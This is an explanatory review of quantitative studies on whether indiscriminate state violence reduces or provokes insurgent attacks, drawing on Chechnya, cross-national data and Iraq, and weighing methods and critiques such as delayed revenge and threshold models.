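
Lyall then looked for patterns that would suggest the strikes were not random. Each day of the week had between 19 and 24 strikes, so the crews did not fire mainly on particular days, such as payday. The yearly counts varied more, from 16 in 2002 to 36 in 2000.

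He also compared the shelled settlements with the others on eight traits: population, poverty, altitude, the number of settlements nearby, the distance to the nearest one, the presence of a Russian garrison, the dominant Sufi brotherhood, and whether a leading rebel commander held sway in the district. By a common rule of thumb, two groups are similar enough if their averages differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the villages vary. All eight traits met this standard, though poverty (0.245) and brotherhood (0.244) barely did. None of the traits predicted shelling well. Altitude was the best predictor, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

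Shelling at random times may still be aimed, since a gunner who wants to make movement dangerous has a reason to fire where insurgents are likely to move. Siroky and Dzutsati (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, found that Russian violence across the wider region was concentrated in districts where one indigenous ethnic group predominated, especially if the district was also densely forested. They extended a dataset that the political scientist Yuri Zhukov had built from news reports, and counted shelling, air raids and the use of armoured vehicles in 200 districts of the North Caucasus from 2000 to 2011. The expected number of incidents roughly doubled with each rise of 25 percentage points in the largest group's share of the population.

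Siroky and Dzutsati explain this by the army's lack of information. Close-knit communities can watch their members and punish informers, and trees block much of the view from satellites. An army that cannot find out who the insurgents are is more likely to attack indiscriminately.

Their finding is compatible with Lyall's because they compare whole districts in several republics, including mainly Russian districts that were not in conflict with Moscow. Lyall compares settlements within range of the same guns, in a republic where almost everyone is Chechen. However, his eight traits do not include forest cover. If the guns hit villages near forests more often, the shelled villages may have differed from the rest in a way that altitude does not capture. Forests shelter insurgents, so this difference would probably have led to more attacks in the shelled villages, but Lyall found fewer.

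### How the comparison works

Lyall accepts that Russian officers may have known things about particular villages that no dataset records, so he did not rely only on the shelling being random. For each of the 159 strikes, he looked for an unshelled village that was similar on the eight traits and on the numbers of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. On June 5, 2005, shells killed one inhabitant of Sharo-Argun, a poor mountain village of 540 people. Lyall paired it with Guni, which had 710 people. Neither village had a garrison, and neither had seen an attack or a sweep in the previous three months.

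In an earlier version of his paper, Lyall called the shelling a natural experiment, meaning that the villages were chosen by chance, much as in a randomized trial. In the published version, he notes that the study doesn't qualify as one because it uses matching. The result therefore depends partly on whether the paired villages were alike.

Lyall then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in attacks in the matched villages from the change in the shelled villages over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the season or the general decline of the insurgency. Lyall counted any insurgent attack on Russian forces, their Chechen allies, local officials or civilians.

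| Average number of insurgent attacks | 90 days before the strike | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.51 |

Attacks fell by 29 percent in the shelled villages and by 5 percent in the matched villages, so some of the drop would have happened without the shelling. The remaining drop of 0.51 attacks is 24 percent of the shelled villages' original 2.11. It stays about the same when Lyall adjusts for all ten matched traits or leaves out the capital, Groznyy, where fighting was heavy.

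Over all 159 strikes, this adds up to about 81 fewer attacks than the 336 in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 136). The average attack before the strikes killed 0.88 soldiers or allied militiamen, so Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 71 such deaths. The shelling killed at least 265 people, nearly four for each death prevented. Lyall calls such shelling morally abhorrent and a war crime.

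The method assumes that without the shelling, attacks would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The matching makes this more plausible because the matched villages had been through equally bad months. If attacks had fallen only because an unusually bad month had passed, they should have fallen just as far in those villages.

Lyall matches villages on attacks in only the 90 days before each strike, so he could still pair a normally quiet village that had three attacks in one bad season with a village that has three every season. If the quiet village was the one shelled, its attacks would have fallen anyway, and the drop would look like an effect of the shelling. A longer record of attacks before each strike would expose such pairs.

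### Deaths, damage and repeated strikes

If shelling makes people want revenge, attacks should rise most where it does the most harm. Lyall tested this with eight measures. Four record whether a strike killed anyone, wounded anyone, or damaged property, and whether the village had been hit more than once. The other four record the amounts, such as the number of dead.

Seven of the eight measures were associated with fewer attacks, but the drop was statistically significant for only two, whether a strike had killed anyone and whether it had wounded anyone. Property damage, the eighth measure, had no clear effect either way. Repeated shelling and the number of dead or wounded also made no clear difference.

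The result for deaths is hard to reconcile with a quick backlash. Once a crew has fired into a village, luck largely determines whether the shell hits an occupied house, so lethal and harmless strikes should have hit fairly similar places. But Lyall warns that he has too few cases to say much about severity. The average strike killed fewer than two people, so his figures are also poor evidence about the destruction of a whole village, as at Liakhovo or Kerdilia.

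### Attacks that moved or went unreported

Insurgents who want to spare their own village can attack from a neighboring one. Shelling would then just move attacks elsewhere, and an officer who looked only at the shelled village would wrongly think the shelling had worked.

To test whether attacks had moved from shelled villages to nearby ones, Lyall compared the villages within five kilometres of each shelled village with the neighbours of its matched village. After a second round of matching, each group had 420 neighbouring villages. Attacks near shelled villages fell from 1.55 to 1.43, and attacks near matched villages fell from 1.72 to 1.62. The two declines are almost identical, so he found no sign that attacks had moved. The earlier version of the paper also reported less violence across the home districts of shelled villages.

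He adds that Chechen insurgents mostly organised by village and seldom raided across district lines, and that the shelling followed no pattern, so nobody could tell which village would be safer to attack from.

Attacks that moved further away could also have distorted the main comparison. If fighters from a shelled village made one attack near a matched village instead of at home, the shelled village would have one attack fewer and the matched village one more. The method would record a difference of two, although the total had not changed. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale within 90 days, since attacks in the matched villages fell slightly.

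Siroky and Dzutsati report that the insurgency later spread from Chechnya into Dagestan, Ingushetia and Kabardino-Balkaria, and that insurgency-related attacks in the North Caucasus killed about 700 people a year between 2010 and 2012. They blame the spread on the way Russia fought the war, but they do not test whether shelling in particular caused it.

Some attacks must also have gone unreported. Lyall drew on more than 35 Russian and Western media sources, including newspapers, human rights organisations, Russian casualty reports and rebel websites, to reduce the effect of any one source's bias. Gaps in reporting do little harm to his comparison if they are about as large before a strike as after it. If shelling made a village harder to report from, perhaps because the residents had fled, the data would show a false drop in attacks. A strike might instead bring in human rights observers,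 who would record attacks that otherwise went unreported, and this would hide part of a real drop.

Lyall's list of strikes is probably also incomplete. It averages about one strike every 13 days for two bases that were supposed to keep up harassing fire. If some of the matched villages were also shelled but the strikes went unrecorded, the comparison would tend to understate the effect of shelling, whether it raised or lowered insurgent attacks. Siroky and Dzutsati, who face the same problem with news reports, argue that journalists seldom miss something as conspicuous as an air raid, but a few shells in a field or a shot at a passing patrol are much easier to miss.

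### What a quiet village means

Lyall treats the drop in attacks as evidence that the shelling weakened the insurgents. The drop might instead mean the insurgency had grown stronger, if insurgents had been attacking civilians to force them to join and could stop once shelling supplied willing recruits. Lyall replies that only 5 percent of attacks in Chechnya were aimed at civilians.

It is much less clear that the shelling changed anyone's allegiance. Villagers might have turned on the local fighters, as Lyall's theory suggests, but the fighters might also have gone into hiding, or the villagers might have fled. Russian commanders may also have used artillery instead of sending patrols, leaving fewer soldiers to attack. Lyall matched villages on the number of sweeps before each strike, which does not show where the troops went afterwards. He acknowledges that a full test of his theory would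 need detailed records of who joined the insurgents and where they moved, which do not exist for Chechnya. There are also no ratings of territorial control, the measure that Kocher and colleagues prefer.

Counts of insurgents can also be misleading. The number of partisan bands rose after the Germans razed Liakhovo, but Lyall cites the historian Alexander Hill, who found that existing bands had split up because German violence made it too dangerous to gather in large groups. Hill concluded that the repression suppressed the partisans until autumn 1943, when it became clear that the war was turning against Germany.

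### Revenge after ninety days

Lyall counted attacks for only 90 days after each strike. This was reasonable, because over a longer period any change is more likely to have causes other than the shelling. But if people wait more than 90 days to take revenge, his count would include the lull but not the retaliation that followed.

Lyall tested this by estimating how the chance of a first attack changed over time. It was highest in the two weeks after a strike, then declined steadily and stopped changing after day 75. He concluded that a longer period would add little. At any given time, a shelled village that had not yet had an attack was about 30 percent less likely to have one than its match.

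The test looks only at the first attack after a strike, so if an unrelated ambush happened in the second week, an act of revenge in the eighth month would not count. The statistical model also allows the risk only to rise steadily or to fall steadily, so it cannot represent a risk that falls for months and then rises.

Lyall also argued from Chechen custom, which calls for revenge. He expected people to take it at once because a delay would look like weakness, and he cited an earlier book by Emil Souleimanov, a political scientist who studies the Caucasus. Souleimanov's later work describes the timing differently.

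Souleimanov and Aliyev (2015), in *Blood Revenge and Violent Mobilization*, interviewed people who had fought in or witnessed the two Chechen wars, and concluded that the desire to avenge dead or injured relatives had driven many Chechens to join the insurgents. This weakens the free-rider argument, since strangers cannot carry out a family's duty of revenge. One former insurgent said that he had to kill his brother's murderer himself: "Otherwise, I couldn't look myself in the eye for the rest of my life." Like most testimony from insurgents, these interviews leave out people too frightened to act.

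The duty to take revenge does not lapse if the avenger has to wait. *Blood Revenge in Civil War*, by Souleimanov, Siroky and Colombo, cites a 25-year-old man on Crete who took revenge in 2005 for an uncle killed in 1958, before he was born. According to the paper, Chechens who could not identify the killer usually consulted their elders and then attacked the smallest group they could connect with him, such as his garrison. That takes time, especially if the killer was an unknown member of a gun crew kilometres away.

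In *Random or Retributive?*, Souleimanov and Siroky (2016) use ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005 and distinguish two kinds of indiscriminate violence that earlier studies had lumped together. Retributive violence punishes a community for an attack that the army connects with it. Random violence, such as harassing fire, hits a community whether or not anyone there has done anything.

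Retributive and random violence both led to retaliation, but in different places. After retributive violence, avengers attacked in other areas at least nine months later, because an attack near home would have brought the army back to their families. Souleimanov (2016), in *Kadyrov represses dissent among European Chechens*, says that Russian forces in the second war often struck the villages and neighbourhoods that insurgents had attacked them from, and that many Chechens therefore went to distant areas to fight. After random violence, people retaliated in the same area at least six months later. They had no such reason to go elsewhere, since the army would shell the village or spare it whatever they did.

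Souleimanov and Siroky agree that both kinds of violence reduced insurgent activity in the short term in the places they hit, but they dispute that this makes the violence effective. They argue that Lyall stopped counting attacks at least three months too early. Since he presents the shelling as random, retaliation should have appeared in the shelled villages themselves. If some of the strikes were punishment, retaliation would have come later still, and often far outside the five kilometres in which he looked for it.

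Delayed revenge could even have made the shelling look more effective than it was. Russian forces shelled the village of Tsa-Vedeno in October 2003 and again in January 2005. The 90 days that Lyall examines before the second strike begin almost a year after the first. Souleimanov and Siroky argue that people might well have been retaliating by then. Any such attacks would have raised the "before" figure for the second strike, and a drop afterwards would have looked like evidence that shelling reduced attacks. Nobody has shown that this happened at Tsa-Vedeno, but the 159 strikes fell on only 73 settlements, so many places were hit more than once.

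In the ethnographic interviews, people who explain an attack as revenge for a bombardment nine months earlier may also have lost relatives to sweeps or disappearances in the meantime. The interviews lack a comparison group of villages that the Russians left alone, so they cannot show how many attacks would have happened anyway. Residents can say where an attacker came from and whom he meant to avenge, information that Lyall's counts lack. But the interviews cannot settle whether the delayed attacks outnumbered the 81 or so that Lyall thinks the shelling prevented.

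A longer version of Lyall's comparison, covering the first year or 18 months after each strike, would help to decide between them. It would have to account for villages shelled again in that time, and the assumption that paired villages would have followed the same path without the strike would be harder to defend. Lyall's finding for the first three months stands, and Souleimanov and Siroky accept it.

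Lyall expects the result to hold in other wars because Chechnya is in many ways a typical ethnic civil war. The delay may not be unique to Chechnya either. Souleimanov and colleagues count 160 civil wars in the past fifty years, 110 of them in countries with a tradition of blood revenge. This count is a loose measure, since the custom may survive in one region and have nothing to do with a war in another.

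### Why the revenge could be postponed

The war officially ended in 2009. Small Wars Journal's *The Other Side of the COIN* calls the relative peace that followed impressive, and says Western scholars have been reluctant to treat Chechnya as a counterinsurgency success because Russia used so many of the methods they advise against. By 2005 the insurgency had already shrunk from an estimated 10,000–12,000 fighters to 500–750. Lyall does not credit the shelling with this decline, and warns against drawing conclusions about the war's outcome from effects he measured over 90 days.

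Souleimanov attributes much of the decline to a Chechen militia, the kadyrovtsy, which Russia's allies set up in the early 2000s. It took its name from the Kadyrov family, who had fought against Russia in the first war and changed sides in the second. Russian commanders had generally not known who the insurgents were, but the kadyrovtsy did, because many of them were former insurgents and their relatives reported on suspicious neighbours. They abducted rebel commanders' relatives, sometimes killing them one by one until the commander surrendered or changed sides. Recruits knew that their own relatives would die if they deserted. The militia also sent them against the families of other insurgents, so that blood feuds tied them to the Kadyrovs.

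The relatives were victims because of their kinship, whatever they had done. But the threat was aimed at a particular fighter, who could end it by giving up, while a villager under harassing fire had no such choice.

According to Souleimanov, the militia grew to as many as 7,000 men, backed by tens of thousands of Russian troops, and the insurgents dwindled to dozens. Most Chechens kept away from the insurgency because they feared what would happen to their families. He says hundreds or perhaps thousands still intend to take revenge on Ramzan Kadyrov, who now rules Chechnya, or on his relatives and men, but are waiting until they can do it without getting their own families killed. He expects that if Moscow withdrew its support, Kadyrov and dozens of his relatives would probably be killed.

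## Very high levels of violence: the threshold argument

The studies of Vietnam and Chechnya compare places that suffered some violence with places that suffered less or none, so they do not show what would happen if the perpetrator kept increasing the violence. Zhukov (2023), in *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)*, argues that government violence raises insurgent violence at low and moderate levels but lowers it past a certain threshold, even if the government is killing more innocent people than the insurgents are. If Zhukov is right, many governments that provoked a backlash did so because they stopped short of the threshold.

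Scholars of protest had been proposing a similar curve since the 1960s. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes used Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa (1899–1902) to examine when indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas. Zhukov adds an explanation of why the curve should bend and tests it on incidents from dozens of conflicts.

### How the two sides outbid each other

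Zhukov's model has a government, insurgents and neutral civilians. The government and the insurgents each want to be the only force that can tax, recruit and punish, and both need civilian collaboration to do so. Civilians put safety first and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, so threats influence them more than promises do.

Each side therefore tries to make collaboration with the other more dangerous than collaboration with itself. When the government attacks more of the insurgents' supporters, the insurgents have to attack more of the government's supporters to keep up. Zhukov calls this coercive outbidding.

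Neither side can escalate forever, because ammunition runs out and laws, rules of engagement and social norms restrain commanders. Until the insurgents reach their upper limit, they answer every increase in government violence with more attacks. Once government violence goes beyond what they can match, their supporters die faster than the government's, civilians stop collaborating with them, and they cannot replace the fighters they lose, so their attacks collapse.

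Whether a government can reach the threshold depends on the upper limit of the violence it can inflict. If the threshold lies above that limit, more government violence only brings more insurgent violence. Neither side knows the other's limit in advance, so a government finds out whether it can pass the threshold by trying.

### Violence in place of information

The height of the threshold depends on how accurately each side targets the other's supporters. Suppose the insurgents hit a government supporter with three shots in four, because they live among the people they are shooting at, and the government hits an insurgent supporter with only one shot in four. Zhukov points out that the government must then fire three times as many shots to keep the losses even.

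The table assumes that the insurgents can fire at most 100 shots a month, a figure invented for the example. They then hit 75 government supporters, and the government has to hit 75 insurgent supporters to match them.

| Government shots that hit an insurgent supporter | Shots needed to match the insurgents | Shots that go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | 300 | 225 |
| One in two | 150 | 75 |
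| Three in four | 100 | 25 |

A badly informed government that can fire 400 shots will win, and one that can fire only 250 will not. If a government improves its accuracy from one shot in four to one in two, it needs half as many shots, and a third as many miss. Zhukov writes that "violence is a substitute for information". An army that does not know who its enemies are therefore has the strongest reason to escalate.

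Evidence from Syria fits the idea that armies substitute between targeted and indiscriminate violence. Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that internet access let the Syrian government watch its opponents and pick out individuals, and that cutting the network left it with less information about whom to target. In early figures from Gohdes (2014), about one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was none. The government may also have cut the network in places it was about to bombard, so information may not explain the whole difference.

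The weak point in Zhukov's model is its assumption that people who take a side are exposed only to the other side's violence, while neutral people are exposed to both. That is reasonable for assassinations, but a shell fired into a village also kills the government's supporters. If many of the 225 stray shots hit them, siding with the government provides much less safety than the model implies. Zhukov in effect assumes that supporters will be spared, an assurance that American bombing in Vietnam did not give. The assumption is closer to the truth where a government can move its supporters out of range, as happened with the camps in Dinh Tuong.

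### Fourteen Chechen districts

Zhukov first tested the threshold in Chechnya, using reports from Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation. He counted incidents by month in each of the republic's 14 districts from May 2000 to March 2012. He recorded 35,130 acts of violence by Russian forces and their local allies and 9,451 by insurgents. In an average month a district had 17 government operations and 5 insurgent attacks, and the highest monthly counts were 346 and 64.

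Zhukov then estimated how many insurgent attacks occurred one month after each level of government violence. Armies do not choose that level at random, so he gave less weight to months in which it was predictable from the district's circumstances. He also adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all of Chechnya at once.

Zhukov fitted a smooth curve to the data. The curve predicts less than one attack after a month with no operations, 18 after a month with 100, and less than one again after a month with 250. Zhukov also fitted two straight lines, one below and one above the cut-off that gave the best fit. That cut-off was 187 operations a month, where the predicted number of attacks drops from 297 to under 20.

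Both methods find a rise and then a fall, but they disagree on where the fall begins. The figures for the smooth curve imply a peak at roughly 120 operations, well below 187. The predicted 297 attacks are more than four times as many as any district had in a month. Zhukov fitted the lines to the logarithm of the number of attacks, so a line that fits the many quiet months rises steeply when it reaches the few violent ones. He acknowledges that most months lie far to the left of the peak. The evidence that moderate violence goes with more attacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence about extreme violence.

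Cause and effect may also run the other way, as when armies bomb places where insurgents are already strong. At the highest levels of violence, an army may be able to carry out hundreds of operations in a month because the local insurgents are already beaten. Zhukov's weights can correct only for variables in his data, and the two monthly variables he names, temperature and rainfall, have little to do with what Russian commanders knew.

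Zhukov counts an arrest, a sweep, an artillery barrage and an air strike as one incident each. A month with 187 operations might have been one of mass killing or mass arrests, and the total does not separate selective from indiscriminate violence. This is a serious problem in Chechnya, because the kadyrovtsy, who often knew exactly whose family to threaten, were taking over much of the war in these years. Some of the fall that Zhukov attributes to the amount of violence could be due to better information.

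Zhukov also tests only for effects one month later. Souleimanov and Siroky found that Chechens took revenge six months or more after an attack. If the month before the revenge was quiet in that district, Zhukov's method would link the revenge to that month instead of to the violence that provoked it.

### Seventy-one countries

Chechnya might be a special case, since a powerful army with few constraints was fighting fairly isolated insurgents. Zhukov therefore repeated the analysis for 71 countries, by province and month, using four datasets of incident reports. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) includes violence in which nobody died, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's event dataset (UCDP) includes only events with at least one death. The other two are the Social Conflict Analysis Database (SCAD) and the Political Instability Task Force's record of atrocities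 (PITF). In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from the smooth curve and the second from the cut-off method.

| Dataset | Countries | Attacks rise, then fall | Attacks only rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 52 | 94% / 96% | 4% / 2% |
| UCDP | 33 | 85% / 94% | 12% / 6% |
| SCAD | 35 | 71% / 80% | 9% / 3% |
| PITF | 24 | 60% / 65% | 5% / 5% |

Zhukov interprets the countries in the last column as those whose governments never reached the threshold. Some countries, including about a third of those in the atrocity data, fit neither pattern.

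These shares are weaker evidence than they look, because a smooth curve of this kind can easily show a peak that isn't there. If violence provokes insurgents strongly at first and then less and less, without ever reducing their attacks, the best-fitting curve may still turn downward at the highest levels of violence. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) examines two possibilities in a mathematical model of combat. In one, harm to civilians brings the insurgents more recruits up to a point and fewer after that, and in the other, recruitment levels off. The paper assumes these shapes and does not estimate them, so it cannot show which is right, but under some conditions a government in the model loses because it has increased its firepower.

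The location of the peak is also suspicious. In all four datasets in Zhukov's (2023) *Online Appendices*, the smooth curve typically peaks at about half the level of the country's most violent month on record. A peak will fall there if one extreme month happens to precede an ordinary number of attacks, because that single month holds down the right-hand end of the curve. For the atrocity data, Zhukov kept countries with as few as three different monthly levels of violence, and a curve with one bend can fit three levels exactly. The cut-off method is less exposed to this problem and fits better in all four datasets. Its thresholds are lower, at around a fifth of the level of the most violent month.

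The share of governments that never reach the threshold is also unclear. In the table, it ranges from 2 to 12 percent, and from 2 to 6 percent with the cut-off method. But when Zhukov uses that method to compare groups of countries, the share is 33 percent among governments with few secret police agencies, which are the great majority of governments. The appendix gives 27 percent for the same group. Zhukov does not explain how either figure fits with the 2 to 6 percent in the table.

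The threshold argument is also hard to test, because its defenders can attribute almost any failure to too little violence. Cederman et al. (2020) found that state violence against civilians from particular ethnic groups made an ongoing war more likely to continue. Zhukov could reply that most of those governments did not use enough violence to reach the threshold. In 1971 Pakistan's army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh on a scale that Military Strategy Magazine counts among the worst genocides in history, and it still lost the territory after India invaded. Zhukov could reply that outside help had raised the threshold. Both replies may be correct, but unless the threshold can be identified before a war ends, no defeat can count against the theory.

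### What lowers the threshold, and the price

Zhukov names three ways a government can reach the threshold with less violence. It can gather better intelligence, which has the effect illustrated in the table of shots. It can cut the insurgents off from foreign money and weapons, so that they depend on local people whom the government can frighten. It can also censor the press and public discussion, which makes it harder for insurgents to persuade people to support them.

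He has the most evidence on intelligence, which he measures by the number of secret police agencies a country had when the conflict began. In the tenth of countries with the most agencies, the smooth curve peaked at 5.7 standard deviations above the average monthly level of violence, compared with 11.5 in other countries. The cut-off method gave thresholds of 1.3 and 3.9. On three of his four measures, thresholds were also higher where people could discuss politics freely. Foreign support for the insurgents made little difference.

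The finding on secret police reverses in the UCDP data, where governments with many secret police agencies had the higher threshold on three of four measures. By the cut-off method, their threshold was 10.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for other governments. The claim that well-informed governments need to kill less is therefore weakest in the dataset that includes only events with at least one death.

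Secret police are also good at hiding what they do. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal model to show that a regime may repress more when concealment becomes easier, even though visible repression declines. In the records of Brazil's military dictatorship, the researchers found that revealed and concealed repression moved in opposite directions. A police state may therefore seem to have a low threshold because much of its violence never reached the news reports that Zhukov's datasets draw on.

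Whatever the exact numbers, each of these measures takes freedom away from people who never rebelled. Zhukov finds that countries emerging from civil war have more secret police agencies than countries long at peace, and that the number starts to fall only about 40 years after the war. Citizens of the postwar countries also have less freedom to travel abroad and to talk about politics. These restrictions seem to help rulers. Fifty years after a civil war, more than 75 percent of the regimes that had created new secret police agencies were still in power, compared with 47 percent of those that had not. However, regimes able to build such agencies may have been stronger to begin with. Zhukov concludes that a government that wins by coercion must keep its means of coercion, or a new challenger may appear. He cites Chechnya, where violence returned in the 1990s after two centuries of disarmament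 campaigns and deportation.

By the cut-off method, 40 percent of governments that had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights before the conflict never reached the threshold, compared with 2 percent of those that had not. Zhukov takes this as a sign that treaties may restrain governments during war.

In the model, such restraint is a failure because the government did not crush its opponents. But "works" in Zhukov's title means only that insurgents attack less. It does not account for the civilians killed before or after a government reaches the threshold. Zhukov calls the finding "grim" and says he is not advising dictators, who already behave as the theory predicts. His results cannot show that a government makes a mistake when it stops short because the next step is mass murder.

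### Accuracy instead of amount

In *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, Zhukov (2026) asks why one side in a war often keeps up violence while the other holds back. His new model undercuts part of the earlier one. In the new model, a government's stray fire also hits the people who collaborate with it, which removes the doubtful assumption about assurance.

The result depends on two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the government's selectivity, here the share of its violence that falls on the enemy's collaborators. The other is the average civilian's exposure to stray violence as opposed to targeted violence. Each additional unit of violence moves civilians toward the government if selectivity is the larger number, and away from it if selectivity is the smaller. With selectivity at 0.25 and exposure at 0.5, the government loses collaboration, and doubling the violence doubles the loss.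 More violence never reverses the direction of the effect, so a government that lacks the information to target collaborators cannot win collaboration by increasing its violence.

A government may escalate anyway if oil revenue, foreign troops or recruits from elsewhere let it fight without local support. Indiscriminate violence still kills some enemy supporters by chance, and such a government can keep fighting after losing the goodwill of everyone else, whereas in the earlier model the side that civilians abandon collapses.

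Zhukov tested this on 136 datasets covering conflicts in 50 countries. Greater selectivity made a government significantly more likely to persist in one-sided violence in 53 of them, and significantly less likely in none. In 16, the government persisted even in districts where its violence was mostly indiscriminate. One example is Yemen between 2015 and 2019, where Zhukov attributes the government's persistence to the weapons and supplies that the Saudi-led coalition brought in.

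Zhukov measures selectivity by the share of government attacks aimed at armed opponents rather than civilians, so an army that falsely reports dead villagers as fighters will look more selective than it was. The data also cover only what the armed sides did, and he infers from their persistence in violence that they expected to gain by it. They may have been wrong, as American commanders were about the bombing of South Vietnam.

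## Iraq and Afghanistan: whose violence civilians punish

The studies of Vietnam and Chechnya measure whether a government's own violence helps or hurts it. In the recent wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents and foreign troops killed civilians in the same districts, and both wars left detailed records. Researchers could therefore ask whether civilians react only to the harm or also to who caused it. If only the harm matters, perhaps because frightened people want the fighting to stop, civilians should react the same way whoever caused it. If blame matters, a civilian's death should help the insurgents when foreign troops caused it and hurt them when insurgents did.

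Most of the deaths in these studies were collateral damage, meaning that the killers were aiming at someone else. They had not chosen the victims even by where they lived, as American planners chose hamlets. But collateral damage gives civilians as little assurance as shelling does. American troops in Iraq also punished some communities on purpose. In Dhuluaya, a village 50 miles north of Baghdad, they bulldozed the farmers' fruit groves. An officer explained to a local delegation, "you know who is in the resistance and you do not tell us".

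### Iraq, week by week

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, followed Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. Military reports recorded 168,730 attacks, about six per district per week, mostly on Iraqi government forces and the American-led Coalition. Data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit organisation that collects reports from the media, hospitals and morgues, and covered 59,245 deaths whose district was known. Condra and Shapiro divided the deaths into killings by the Coalition, killings by insurgents attacking troops or officials, sectarian murders, and killings by unknown people.

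Soldiers tend to kill more civilians in weeks of heavy fighting, which would distort a simple comparison here, as it would in Vietnam. Condra and Shapiro get around this by relying on the role of chance in whether an attack kills civilians. Two similar bombs may go off in the same street, and one kills a woman who happened to be passing a window while the other kills nobody. The correlation between the number of attacks in a district one week and the number the next was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The same correlation was only 0.04 for civilians killed by the Coalition and 0.14 for those killed by insurgents.

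They compared changes rather than levels. If the Coalition killed nobody in a district in the first week of May and five people in the second, they looked at how attacks changed between the second week and the third. This removes the effect of lasting differences between districts, such as long-standing hostility to Americans. They also adjusted for the average trend in each half-year among districts of the same sectarian type (Sunni, Shia, Kurdish or mixed).

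The table gives their estimates of the change in the next week's attacks per 100,000 residents, scaled up to 100 deaths for readability. The 95 percent confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Districts | Per 100 civilians killed by the Coalition | Per 100 civilians killed by insurgents |
|---|---|---|
| All Iraq | +0.3 (0.0 to +0.5) | −1.7 (−3.3 to −0.1) |
| Mixed | +0.3 (+0.1 to +0.5) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.3) |
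| Sunni | +2.7 (−7.0 to +12.3) | −3.2 (−13.6 to +7.2) |
| Shia | −1.1 (−2.6 to +0.4) | −0.6 (−1.4 to +0.2) |
| Kurdish | −6.9 (−20.7 to +6.8) | −2.2 (−13.0 to +8.6) |

Attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did, as we would expect if civilians blame the side responsible. This pattern is clear only in the mixed districts. The estimates for Sunni districts are larger but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

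As a second method, Condra and Shapiro grouped district-weeks with similar levels and trends of attacks over the previous five weeks, then compared weeks with more and fewer civilian deaths within each group. Each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people the following week. The median Coalition incident killed two people, which would mean about 0.9 extra attacks in a district of average size, roughly a seventh of the usual weekly number. The average insurgent incident killed 3.7 people, which would mean about 0.4 fewer attacks in a mixed district of typical size. (The published text gives 3.6 fewer, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The estimate for insurgent killings is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

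The two methods agree on the direction of the effects but not on their size. By the first method, an insurgent killing affects attacks about six times as much as a Coalition killing. By the second, a Coalition killing affects them about eight times as much as an insurgent one, and the Coalition's effect per death is about 60 times as large as by the first method. One possible reason is that a few battles with very many deaths strongly influence the first estimate. Because the methods disagree, the data are poor evidence of which side's killings had the larger effect per death.

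The differences between areas are also uncertain. Within the matched groups, Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular, reacted more than twice as strongly to Coalition killings as the country did on average, and did not react measurably to insurgent killings. That fits the idea that people forgive the side they already favour. The article's abstract says that mixed districts did not react against the Coalition, but they did in the results from both methods. The matched results for mixed districts are also identical, to the third decimal, to those for the whole country, although the national sample is three times as large, so one of the two columns may be a copying error.

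Whichever figures are right, the effect was brief. Attacks stayed higher for two to five weeks after Coalition killings and lower for one week after insurgent killings. In a 2010 draft, Condra and Shapiro estimated that the effect lasted less than four weeks.

They checked for reverse causation, since commanders who expected attacks might have ordered more raids and so killed more civilians. Future changes in civilian deaths were not correlated with present changes in attacks, which makes this less likely. A formal test did find some evidence, at about the 10 percent level, that Coalition killings anticipated later attacks. When they dropped 693 unusual district-weeks, this evidence weakened and the estimates grew slightly. They had no data on Coalition troop numbers in each district, so they could not fully rule out reverse causation.

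### Why one telephone call can matter

Condra and Shapiro attribute the pattern to civilians informing on insurgents. Iraqi insurgents seem to have had enough fighters, and the Coalition had far more firepower than it could use. The insurgents were limited by the danger that somebody would tell the soldiers where they were. If soldiers kill a bystander, some neighbours stop giving them information, so the soldiers make fewer successful raids and insurgents can plant more bombs. If a bomb meant for a patrol kills the bystander, neighbours tell the soldiers more, which leads to more successful raids and fewer bombs.

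People might have several reasons to punish a side for killing civilians. Calling in a tip is an easy way to take revenge, and much safer than joining a militia. A death also shows people which side is more dangerous to them on their own street, and how either side might treat them if it ruled the country. Condra and Shapiro do not try to decide among these reasons.

Free riding is a problem for this explanation, since a person who expects a tip to change nothing has no reason to risk giving one. Condra and Shapiro answer that in Iraq one or two tips could change a good deal. The Coalition generally raided a house once two independent sources had pointed to it, and used single tips to plan patrols. A successful raid could weaken the insurgents in an area for weeks or months. Informing also takes less coordination than openly expelling insurgents, because one person can do it with a telephone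 and some privacy. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found fewer insurgent attacks where mobile coverage had expanded, which they attribute to safer informing.

Condra and Shapiro had no data on tips, which the military kept secret, so they looked for indirect signs of informing. The effects came from the more urban half of the districts, where more people can see what insurgents are doing and insurgents have more trouble working out who talked. They were clearest in mixed districts, where no single militia could police everyone. They also appeared for gunfire and roadside bombs, which expose the attackers to informers. Mortar and rocket attacks, which can be launched from far away, fell after Coalition killings, perhaps because insurgents who feel safer from informers go back to riskier kinds of attack.

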